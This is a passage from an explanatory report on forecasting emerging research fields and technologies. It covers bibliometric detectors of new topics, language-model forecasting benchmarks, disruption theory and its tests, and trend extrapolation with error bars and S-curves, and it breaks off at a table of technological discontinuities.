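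Klavans and colleagues ran the largest test. They divided tens of millions of papers from the Scopus database into about 100,000 *research communities*, each a cluster of papers linked by citations. They counted a community's growth as exceptional if its share of all papers rose by more than 8% a year, measured from its last peak to three years after the forecast. For a community at its peak when the forecast is made, that means a total rise of about 26% over three years. In the 2014 test, only about 4% of communities with at least 20 papers a year met this threshold.

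Each community's score depends on how recently it peaked, how recent its papers are, whether its references are becoming more recent, and how many of its papers appear in 250 leading journals. The researchers express each measure in standard deviations above the average community, then weight and add them. For software-defined networking in 2014, the sum was:

0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 3.80

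This was the highest score in computing, and the community's share of papers then grew by 46% a year. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing communities passed the 8% threshold. The table gives results for every field, with the CSI calculated from precision and recall.

| Field, 2014 forecasts | Communities that took off | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 139 | 46% | 68% | 38% |
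| Computing | 172 | 43% | 65% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 98 | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| Medicine | 113 | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Basic physics | 10 | 36% | 50% | 26% |
| Engineering | 163 | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Sustainability | 134 | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Infectious disease | 21 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Law, politics and economics | 155 | 20% | 30% | 13% |

Six of the nine fields reach the pass mark, although basic physics does so with only five correct flags. In computing, where about 5% of communities took off, a flagged community was roughly eight times as likely to take off as one picked at random. This is a good result, but a forecaster working in 2014 could not have matched it exactly, because the researchers set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of communities that later took off. They also chose the weights using outcomes from the 2013 and 2014 forecasts, so the 2014 results are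 not an independent test.

The method also works best on topics that are already fairly visible. When the researchers included communities with fewer than 20 papers a year, where a new field would first show up, the CSI stayed below 25% in every year they tested.

The record for AI is thin. None of the top ten computing communities in 2014 was about neural networks, although deep learning was already spreading quickly. The list did include the internet of things and wireless charging for electric vehicles. In a second set of forecasts, from 2018, Klavans and colleagues named ten communities in a discipline centred on AI, including image captioning, few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) and generative adversarial networks, then a leading way to produce artificial images. None was specifically about language models or the transformer, the design that Google researchers had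 published in 2017 and that GPT-2 later used. The plan was to score these forecasts once data for 2021 were available, but Gracia found no sign that anyone had done so.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked only at AI, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Their early-warning signature flags a topic that meets four conditions:

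- it first reached three papers a year within the past three years;
- its number of papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years;
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences;
- it has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The test applied the signature to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted a success if a topic's annual papers at least tripled by 2025. The signature flagged 71 topics, of which 19 tripled, and missed 11 others that did. Precision was 27%, against a base rate of 13.5%, and recall was 63%. The critical success index (hits as a share of hits, misses and false alarms combined) was 23%, just under the FUSE pass mark. Two of the misses were interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) and generative models, which had been around too long to count as new.

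The growth of the five conferences also made tripling easier. They accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 level and counted as a false alarm.

Khanbayov and Kurban then applied the signature to 2025 and found 126 candidates. If the precision stays at 27%, about 34 of them will take off. The candidates they highlight for 2026–2028 include AI agents, world models (which predict how an environment will respond to an action), and reasoning, which grew from 47 papers to 216 in a year. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts against future conference proceedings.

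### Future information in past data

Most of these results come from back-tests, in which researchers treat a past year as the present and forecast what followed. A fair back-test uses only the data available at the time, which is difficult because databases keep adding papers from earlier years. When Klavans and colleagues first downloaded the papers published in 2012, Scopus had about 2.17 million. After three updates, the last in 2018, it had 2.42 million, 11% more. Their newer map of science also used citations from later years to decide which 2014 papers belonged together. Its precision in computing was 48%, compared with 43% for the older map, but the gain may come from better clustering or from information that a forecaster in 2014 did not have.

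Researchers' knowledge of later events can also leak into a method. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after looking at five well-known successes. One of these was 3D Gaussian splatting, a scene-rendering method that emerged at the conferences only in 2024.

Gracia found a data leak in a test of a program for detecting new topics in medical research. The test gave a revised version of the program data up to 2025 for every past year, so it could "predict" in 2021 that papers on COVID-19 would decline. Without the later data, the revised version did far worse than the one it was meant to improve.

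One remedy is to commit to a forecast before anyone can know the outcome. In Gracia's protocol, the forecaster fixes a date, the pool of candidate topics, a list of 20 picks and the rule for judging them. The forecaster then publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. A pick is a *champion* if it has at least 100 papers in the third year after the date, and at least three times as many as in the year before the date. It is a *failure* if the number has fallen by 30% or more. The protocol compares the result with a random draw from the same pool, because a detector that chooses from a promising pool will look good even if its ranking is useless.

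Gracia first tried these rules on past data, with 20 picks for each year from 2017 to 2022.

| Method | Champions, out of 120 | Failures, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection (sudden rises in activity) | 45 | 10 |
| Random draw from the detector's own pool | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Gracia's detector | 85 | 3 |

Picking the fastest-growing topics produced more than twice as many failures as champions, so recent growth alone is a poor predictor. The detector did far better, and much of its advantage came from narrowing the pool. However, Gracia could see these outcomes while developing it, keeps its workings secret, and has a financial interest in the company that sells its lists. The 85 champions are therefore weak evidence of future accuracy. Better evidence should come from six sealed lists due to be judged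 in 2029 and 2030, although only two test the exact program in the table.

Gracia also compared the detector with eight research funders, taking the topics that each funder named in the most grants, up to 20 a year. Between 21% and 36% of the funders' topics became champions, compared with 71% of the detector's and 22% of randomly chosen topics. This isn't a fair test of the funders' judgement, because it counts only grants that use a topic's exact name and because funders have aims other than increasing the number of papers.

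The timing of the grants is more useful to a forecaster. The US National Institutes of Health had named 56 of the detector's 63 distinct champions in a grant before the detector listed them, typically almost five years earlier. However, the agency funds so many topics that those it supported were barely more likely than the rest of the pool to become champions. Grant records can help a forecaster spot a field early, but they are little help in predicting whether it will grow.

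### Language models as forecasters of science

Language models might do better because they can read papers as well as count them. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI systems research topics that were mature by 2024, such as large language models, and asked for the little-known problems and methods of 2019–2023 that later became important to each topic. The answer key had 66 such precursors for 25 topics, seven of which had none. To build it, the researchers looked for ideas that were rare at first and then became steadily more common, and two of the researchers checked each idea by hand.

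The best system had an F1 score of 10.1%. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. No system's ten most confident answers covered more than 18.5% of the key. The task was in one way easier than forecasting, because the systems already knew which topics had succeeded, and some had probably seen later papers in training. But the key is incomplete. Two reviewers judged 57% and 49% of a set of 100 answers that had counted as wrong to be plausible. The scores therefore show poor agreement with one list and probably understate how many sensible ideas the systems produced.

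*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting more directly with CUSP, which covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. It scores each of six models on advances published after that model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when asked which of four possible methods would work, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49% of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date. No model did better than 53% on these questions, and answering "no" to every one would have scored 57%. The questions are demanding because the false ones are altered versions of real findings, so a model has to guess the details of an experiment as well as the general direction of a field.

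All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, with a median error of between 4 and 26 months. Their timing was better for AI than for biology, chemistry, physics or medicine, but their AI predictions were still late. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use, was 79.6%. Every model predicted that a score of 83% would come after May 2026, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% that month. Stronger models released since the study may be less biased toward late dates. For a forecaster who wants early warning, consistently late predictions are worse than random errors of the same size.

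On a subset of 100 AI advances, people given the same background documents answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study. However, they answered after the events, and some may have partly remembered the results despite instructions to skip anything they recognised.

### More papers, or more capability?

Even a perfect forecast of paper counts would not predict capability. Gracia tested whether strong early growth in the literature on a drug distinguished 109 molecules that survived from 16 that were later abandoned, and found that it did no better than chance. Researchers also write about failures and fashions, and about a disease because it is spreading.

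A capability can also improve while the number of papers about it falls. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL, the main language-technology conference, peaked in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Machine translation kept improving, but fewer researchers needed to work on it separately because general language models took over the task.

Papers on language models surged only after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so anyone waiting for the surge would have learned of the technology after the general public. The five conferences accepted fewer than 340 papers a year on the subject up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The JRC reported the topic even later. Zhou and colleagues took large language models, among other AI topics, from its 2024 list of weak signals, which used papers up to June 2023. Interoperable Europe's *JRC Report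 highlights Europe’s position in scientific research* (2025) announced the list's release in April 2025.

Publication counts are least reliable where companies do the leading work and don't publish it. This was a minor problem in 2018, when Google's parent company or Microsoft published more than any other institution in four of the ten AI communities that Klavans and colleagues flagged. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. A laboratory's paper count can fall even as its systems improve. Outside researchers will write about a system once they can use it, but by then it is usually on sale.

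Individual papers can still be early evidence of a capability. The GPT-3 paper, for example, appeared about three years before the number of papers on language models rose sharply.

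## Disruption theory as a forecasting tool

An early version of a technology is often worse than what people already use, so a forecaster has to judge whether it will catch up. The theory of disruptive innovation offers a rule for making that judgment. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School published the theory in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) to explain why well-managed companies lose their markets to newcomers with inferior products.

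### What happened to the disk-drive makers

According to Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation*, a colleague suggested that Christensen study computer disk drives because new generations appear quickly, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies. He collected data on every drive introduced worldwide between 1977 and 1989. According to Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, a defence of the theory by his co-author Michael Raynor, he counted a company as a success if its revenue reached $50 million (in 1987 dollars) in any one of those years, whatever happened to it afterwards.

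*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reports that established companies (*incumbents*) usually led and kept their position when a new type of drive stored more data, which existing customers wanted. When a new type was smaller, lighter and more rugged but no better at storing data, newcomers led and incumbents languished or failed. Christensen called the first type of innovation *sustaining* and the second *disruptive*.

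This happens because of how companies allocate money. An incumbent's best customers have no use for an inferior drive, so a project to build one loses funding to projects with higher margins, even when senior managers support it. A newcomer has few customers and no more profitable project to pursue. As its product improves, it can sell to customers who pay more, while the incumbent finds it more profitable to focus on its most demanding customers than to compete for low-margin sales.

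Christensen and Raynor later extended the theory to include disruptions that begin with people who had no such product. In the 1950s the American company RCA tried to use transistors in its existing market for vacuum-tube equipment. Sony put them in pocket radios for teenagers and moved on to televisions as transistors improved.

### The theory as a procedure

Used for prediction, the theory comes down to five steps:

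1. Find a product that mainstream customers would reject but other people buy, because it is cheap or convenient or because they had nothing before.
2. Check whether incumbents have a reason to ignore those buyers, such as low margins or a tiny market.
3. Measure how fast the product is improving.
4. Estimate how fast mainstream customers' requirements are rising.
5. If the product is improving faster, calculate when it will be good enough for them.

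The answer to step 2 depends on the incumbent. Christensen and colleagues point out that the internet was a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, who could use it to sell more in the way they already did, but a disruptive one for shops.

### When the newcomer catches up

Suppose a newcomer's product delivers a quarter of the performance that mainstream customers require. It improves by 50% a year, while their requirements rise by 15% a year. It catches up after *t* years, when

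0.25 × 1.5^t = 1.15^t

This gives t = ln 4 / ln(1.5/1.15), or about 5.2 years. The table also includes an incumbent whose product starts exactly good enough and improves by 30% a year.

| Year | Required performance | Newcomer | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 132 | 56 | 169 |
| 4 | 175 | 127 | 286 |
| 6 | 231 | 285 | 483 |
| 8 | 306 | 641 | 816 |
| 10 | 405 | 1,442 | 1,379 |

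The newcomer doesn't match the incumbent until year 9.7. By year 5.2, however, the incumbent's product is almost twice as good as most customers need, which Christensen called *overshoot*, and they have little reason to pay extra for it. Overshoot is the theory's most useful idea for forecasting, because a forecaster who waits for the newcomer to have the better product will expect the change four and a half years too late.

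The date is sensitive to both growth rates. The newcomer needs 7.0 years if it improves by 40% a year and 11.3 years if it improves by 30%. If requirements rise by 30% a year instead of 15%, a newcomer improving by 50% a year needs 9.7 years.

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) studied 36 technologies in seven markets and found that the performance curves of competing technologies often crossed more than once. A technology that has overtaken its rival may therefore fall behind again.

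### How many toys stay toys?

Investors and company founders often shorten the theory to the slogan that the next big thing will look like a toy at first. Sony's pocket radio and the early personal computer both fit, but people picked these examples, like most famous weak signals, after the technologies had succeeded. A forecaster needs to know what share of the technologies that look like toys will become important, and examples picked this way can't show that.

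Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new products will become important, and that 8 of those 10 look like toys at first. If 300 of the other 990 also look like toys, then a product that looks like a toy has a 2.6% chance (8 in 308) of becoming important. That is higher than the 1% chance for a product picked at random, but 300 of the 308 products that look like toys will not become important.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because people forget failed toys. Sood and Tellis provide some evidence. They found that technologies that entered a market with lower performance than existing ones rarely disrupted established firms. These technologies weren't cheaper than the older ones either, and incumbents introduced them as often as newcomers did. Raynor himself lists WebCrawler, Infoseek, Lycos and AltaVista as search engines that followed a disruptive path and failed.

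### Checking the theory's own examples

Christensen's first two books on the theory, the second written with Raynor, discuss 77 cases. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh interviewed roughly 80 experts on these cases for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They didn't mention disruption until the end of each interview, and they resolved disagreements between experts on the same case in the theory's favour.

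| What the theory expects | Cases where experts found it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond to the newcomer | 47 (61%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the good matches. The total is low largely because of the overshoot test, which limited the number of cases that could pass all four tests to 17. In a reply the same year, a researcher named Zuckerman argued that overshoot isn't essential to the theory. Without it, though, it is harder to explain why mainstream customers would switch to a product that is still worse than the incumbent's. The experts' reasons for doubting overshoot also matter for the crossing time. Customers of local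 computer networks, for example, found uses for extra speed as soon as it became available. A forecaster who assumed that their requirements would rise by a steady 15% a year would have predicted the crossing too early.

The 62% figure can't serve as a base rate for how often incumbents flounder, because Christensen and Raynor picked the cases to illustrate disruption. King and Baatartogtokh also found other explanations for many of the outcomes. In at least 30% of the cases, many new firms had rushed into a growing market, and newcomers won partly because there were so many of them. If 100 newcomers each have a 2% chance of success and five incumbents each have a 10% chance, four-fifths of the expected winners will still be newcomers. King and Baatartogtokh concluded that managers should treat the theory as a warning, not a prediction.

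### Forecasts that Christensen made in advance

In 1995 Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers were neglecting 1.8-inch drives, as they had neglected earlier small formats. Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed. They replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right. By 2015 the larger 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry, and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more.

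In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt medical imaging that uses radiation. But the established technology kept improving, MRI scanners arrived, and ultrasound remained a specialist tool for uses such as prenatal care. A set of forecasts for six industries, published in 2004, did better. Christensen and colleagues, who made the forecasts, judge that four of the six matched what happened.

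The theory's best-known miss is Christensen's forecast for the iPhone. Just before its launch in 2007, he told an interviewer that it was a sustaining innovation relative to Nokia's phones, so established phone makers had strong reasons to fight back. Digitopoly's *Clay Christensen on the iPhone* (2012) quotes him as saying that "the probability of success is going to be limited". He had applied the theory as written, since Apple was a newcomer with a better and more expensive phone. His forecast can't be given a Brier score because "limited" doesn't specify a probability. A forecast of 10% would score 0.81, and one of 40% would score 0.36.

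Elmer-DeWitt (2012) reports in *What the iPhone wrought* that Christensen later saw the iPhone as disruptive to laptops. Kay (2014) objected in *No universal law predicts the outcome of disruptive innovation* that a theory loose enough to explain everything afterwards explains nothing. This looseness was also a problem before the outcome was known. Around the time of the launch, a MarketingProfs columnist who borrowed from Christensen's theories predicted that the iPhone would succeed because it *was* disruptive. The theory could therefore support a forecast of success or failure, depending on how the forecaster classified the phone.

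Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Apple and the crisis of disruption*, lists two more of Christensen's wrong predictions about Apple. In 2006 he expected the iPod to collapse soon, and in 2012 he expected Samsung and Google to beat Apple by letting different companies supply the parts of a phone. His definition of disruption also excludes some technologies that matter a great deal. Hutt (2016) notes that Christensen didn't count Uber as disruptive, despite its effect on the taxi business.

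### Lepore's attack and the replies

The historian Jill Lepore argued in the *New Yorker* in June 2014 that Christensen had built the theory on a few handpicked cases, many of them flawed, and that it could not reliably predict success or failure (summarised in Poynter, 2014). One of her examples, according to Slate (2014), was the disk-drive maker Seagate, which Christensen had presented as a typical victim of disruption although it remained a leader in its industry. Lepore also pointed to the Disruptive Growth Fund, which opened in 2000 and closed in 2002.

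Christensen agreed that people overuse the word "disruption" but called the article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. He denied launching or managing the fund. Raynor added he didn't know which shares it had held. The fund also opened within weeks of the start of the dot-com crash, so its failure is weak evidence about the theory.

In the Deloitte article, Raynor replied at greater length that disruption doesn't require the incumbent to die or the newcomer to stay on top. He cited the steel industry, where US Steel had revenue of $4.4 billion in 1966 and the newcomer Nucor had $21 million. By 2012 each had a little over $19 billion. The evidence on Seagate partly supports both sides. An expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed said that the company did overlook 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost its lead, but that it and its competitors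 usually responded well to such threats.

Raynor answered the charge of handpicking cases by arguing that case studies are a way to develop a theory and can't test one that deals in probabilities. A test needs a whole group of ventures, including the ones that failed.

### The Intel trials

The chipmaker Intel had such a group: 48 internal ventures that had each received between $250,000 and $2 million from about 1995 to 2005. Thomas Thurston, who worked at Intel's investment arm, used the theory to predict which had survived. The researchers classified each venture from its business plan, without knowing its outcome, and applied these rules:

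| Type of innovation | Circumstances | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sustaining | Intel already sold in that market | Survives |
| Sustaining | Intel was a newcomer | Fails |
| Disruptive | An independent unit ran the venture | Survives |
| Disruptive | An existing division ran it | Fails |

According to Thurston in Xconomy's *How to Predict Whether a Startup Will Succeed or Fail* (2010), the predictions were right more than 85% of the time. But Christensen and colleagues put the survival rate at about 10%, so always predicting failure would have been right about 90% of the time.

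The rules could still have been useful. Suppose that five of the 48 ventures survived, and that the rules predicted survival for four of those five and for six that failed. The rules would be right in 41 cases, or 85%. An investor who backed those ten ventures would have four survivors, whereas ten chosen at random would include about one. But a different set of rules could also reach 85% while missing every survivor, so the test results need to include precision and recall.

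Raynor then tested the theory on business students at three universities. Each student read six disguised plans from the Intel group and predicted which ventures had survived, doing no better than chance. After a short lesson on disruption theory, they judged six more. *Disruption theory as a predictor of innovation success/failure* (Raynor, 2011) reports that they became up to 50% more accurate, meaning that the survival rate among the ventures they chose rose from about 10% to as much as 15%. Some of the gain may have come from practice. *Disruptive Innovation*, in strategy+business, describes a follow-up with plans from venture-capital pitches, in which disruption theory also outperformed other theories.

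Thurston extended his analysis to hundreds of other companies and again reported 85% accuracy. By 2015 he was claiming 66% accuracy for companies that would last five years and 88% for those that wouldn't, according to Dataconomy's *This programme knows if your startup will be successful* (2015). He also claimed to have predicted Uber's success, which is a problem for the theory if Christensen was right that Uber wasn't disruptive.

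Predictions made before a company's fate is known are a better test. In the Xconomy interview, Thurston named ARM processors as the biggest threat to Intel and predicted that Complete Genomics, a company offering cheap DNA sequencing, would survive. Apple has since replaced Intel's chips with ARM-based ones in its Macs, which counts in his favour. The Chinese company BGI bought Complete Genomics in 2013. Thurston hadn't said whether a takeover counted as survival, so that forecast could be scored either way.

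### Capabilities without customers

Forecasting with disruption theory starts with a product that already has users, even if only a few. GPT-2 was not for sale in 2019, so a forecaster could not have asked which customers the incumbents were ignoring. Forecasters could ask this in mid-2020, when the first developers got access to GPT-3, but by then the GPT-3 paper had already shown what the model could do.

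When a capability has no market, there are no customers to set the level of performance it must reach. Proofs of open problems in number theory, for example, have no mainstream demand and no incumbent whose neglect of a new method could serve as a clue. A forecaster can instead use a fixed standard, such as human experts' score on a benchmark. If a system scores a quarter of that standard and its score grows by 50% a year, it reaches the standard in about 3.4 years.

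The result then depends entirely on the 50%, which disruption theory can't provide. Raynor's account of successful newcomers relies on an *enabling technology* that keeps improving, as semiconductors did for makers of personal computers. Someone has to forecast that improvement before applying the theory. The theory becomes more useful once people start using a new capability. A company that sells programming courses, for instance, could look for people who would never have paid for a course but are learning from a coding assistant, and ask how soon the assistant will be good enough for its own students.

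## Extrapolating technology trends, with error bars

To estimate when a technology will be good enough for some purpose, forecasters usually start by measuring how fast it has improved so far and assuming the trend will continue. Under Moore's law, a technology improves as time passes, while under Wright's law it improves as people make more of it.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, a rise of about 40% a year. The general version of Moore's law applies to any technology that improves by a constant percentage each year. For the cost of one unit, it is

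c = c₀e^(−gt)

where c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years and g is the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate a gain of 0.50 for transistors, 0.10 for solar modules and 0.02 for American milk, which means that costs fell by about 39%, 10% and 2% a year. Some technologies have no such trend. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting fall, and the cost of nuclear electricity has risen.

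Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. He found that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number made so far) doubles:

c = Bx^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly costs fall. If w is 0.32, each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20%. A product that costs $100 after 1,000 units will cost $80 after 2,000 and $64 after 4,000. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

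*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these rules and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. In back-tests, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

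The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. The laws give different forecasts only when production's growth rate changes. If production started to double every 18 months, costs would fall by about 14% a year under Wright's law but still by about 7% under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to say which law is right.

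### Forecasting without production

Wright's law is hard to use for a technology that has not reached the market, because there may be no production to count. It also isn't obvious what a "unit" of a language model would be. Researchers who study AI scaling laws use computing power or data instead, but these are inputs to a model rather than a count of products made.

Even for ordinary products, a forecaster who uses Wright's law must first forecast production. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 products, assuming that future production was already known. Despite this advantage, Wright's law did about as well as Moore's. They conclude that Moore's law is just as good and more convenient if current trends continue, while Wright's law can help a government estimate what it would gain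 by increasing production. That use depends on production causing costs to fall, but some of the causation may run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee, who found large technical improvements in products that companies had barely begun to make. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright's original study covered better ways to manufacture a fixed design and left out new designs. It could not have detected the kind of progress Funk and Magee found. Moore's law is therefore the more practical starting point for capabilities that exist only in laboratories. But it leaves out the causes of progress, so it can't show when the funding or ideas behind a trend are about to run out.

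### Progress as a random walk

A forecast like "five times better in four years" is incomplete without a range. Farmer and Lafond calculate the range by treating progress as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the technology improves by its average amount (the drift) plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent. If a technology improves unusually fast one year and ends up 20% ahead of its trend line, they forecast from the new position, whereas a fitted straight line would predict a return to the trend. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the fitted line on average, especially over short periods.

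The calculation takes four steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the cost or performance in each year, and work out the yearly changes.
2. Average the last m changes to get the drift.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of those changes, K, which measures how erratic progress has been.
4. Multiply the drift by t, the number of years ahead, and add the result to the latest value.

The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and t years of them add tK² to the variance. The estimated drift is also slightly off. Its own variance is K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies the drift by t, it adds t²K²/m. The total is

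variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

Suppose a technology has improved by an average of 0.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, K is 0.2, and there are 16 past changes. The central forecast for four years ahead is a gain of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, or a factor of e^1.6 ≈ 5. The variance is 0.04 × (4 + 16/16) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is about 0.447. The one-standard-deviation range runs from e^(1.6 − 0.447) to e^(1.6 + 0.447), or from about 3.2 to 7.7. If the model is right, the outcome should fall inside that range about two-thirds of the time.

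The range widens quickly, from 12–49 for an eight-year forecast to roughly 190–1,900 for a sixteen-year one. At sixteen years, the error in the estimated drift contributes as much uncertainty as all the new shocks combined. The estimate also depends only on the first and last values, because the ones in between cancel out, so an unusual first or last year can distort the whole forecast.

### How well the error bars held up

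Farmer and Lafond back-tested the method on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are correlated and a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond then allowed for this correlation, choosing its strength so that the predicted errors matched the observed ones. A single value fitted the results at nearly every horizon.

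They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to improve more erratically. On average, K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly gain. A technology that gains 0.4 a year would typically have a K of 0.32, well above the 0.2 in the example. The table shows how both findings change the four-year forecast, along with the chance that the technology improves at least tenfold.

| Assumptions | One-standard-deviation range | Chance of a tenfold gain |
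|---|---|---|
| K = 0.2, independent shocks | 3.2 to 7.7 | 6% |
| K = 0.2, related shocks | 2.8 to 8.8 | 11% |
| K = 0.32, independent shocks | 2.4 to 10.2 | 17% |
| K = 0.32, related shocks | 1.9 to 12.6 | 23% |

The central forecast is a factor of 5 in every row, but the chance of a tenfold gain almost quadruples. Forecasting questions with high thresholds therefore require good estimates of both the volatility and the trend. With only a few years of data, K is also uncertain, which widens the range further.

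The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond compared solar modules, whose costs had fallen by about 10% a year, with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. They expected solar modules to become cheaper than the rival in about 11 years, and could give a probability for any earlier or later date. They also estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

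The test is easier than real forecasting because the researchers removed 13 of their original 66 technologies, those whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting from the first six years of data would not have known which ones to remove. The error bars therefore show how far progress strays from its trend in technologies that did improve, but not how often a promising technology stops improving or never starts.

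The data are also costs, mostly of chemicals, energy and electronics. A cost can keep halving for decades, but a benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so extrapolating it exponentially will soon give an impossible result.

### S-curves and the missing ceiling

Many forecasters expect progress to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve:

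y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of L and growth starts to slow. A forecaster most wants to know L, but early data contain almost no information about it. Long before the midpoint, the curve is nearly identical to the exponential Le^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). The forecaster can then estimate k and the product Le^(−kt₀), but a low ceiling with an early midpoint can give the same product as a high ceiling with a late one.

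The next table compares two logistic curves and an exponential, all with k = 0.5. The first logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 10. The second has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 14.6.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
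| 14 | 88 | 425 | 739 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 | 14,841 |

In year 4 the three values are within about 5% of each other, which is less than the measurement error in many technology data sets. By year 20 the highest is 150 times the lowest. In practice the problem is worse, because the forecaster doesn't know k either. *Distinguishing logistic curves* gives an example in which a slightly slower exponential closely follows a logistic curve up to the logistic's midpoint.

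More frequent measurements don't solve this. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated points from a known curve and tried to recover the curve from them. When all the points came from before the midpoint, the fit could fail or be very uncertain, and adding more such points did not make it succeed. A few points spread along the whole curve were more useful than many at one end. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) notes that S-curves are therefore least reliable early in a technology's life, when forecasts would be most valuable. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, found too little evidence to conclude that machine learning outperforms growth curves and conventional statistics, though newer methods may eventually do better.

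A forecaster can sometimes take the ceiling from a law of physics or the maximum score on a test. But a maximum score limits only the measurement, since a system can keep improving after it has answered every question. A supposed physical limit can also be wrong. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that no material could do this above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a new kind of superconductor that worked at around that temperature, and a year later a related material worked above 90 kelvin. Before these discoveries, an S-curve with its ceiling at 30 kelvin would have seemed well founded.

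### How often progress jumps

The superconductor of 1987 is one of ten large jumps in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The group wanted to know whether AI might improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, so it looked for a base rate in the history of other technologies.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group collected about 90 suggestions of abrupt progress by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching images for steep graphs. The group then looked for data on the suggestions and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention reaches 800 units, it has delivered 100 years of progress in five years, a jump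 of 95 years.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps in 38 trends, counting only those of more than 10 years' progress. The jumps came from 63 events. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years' progress, and *robust* if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
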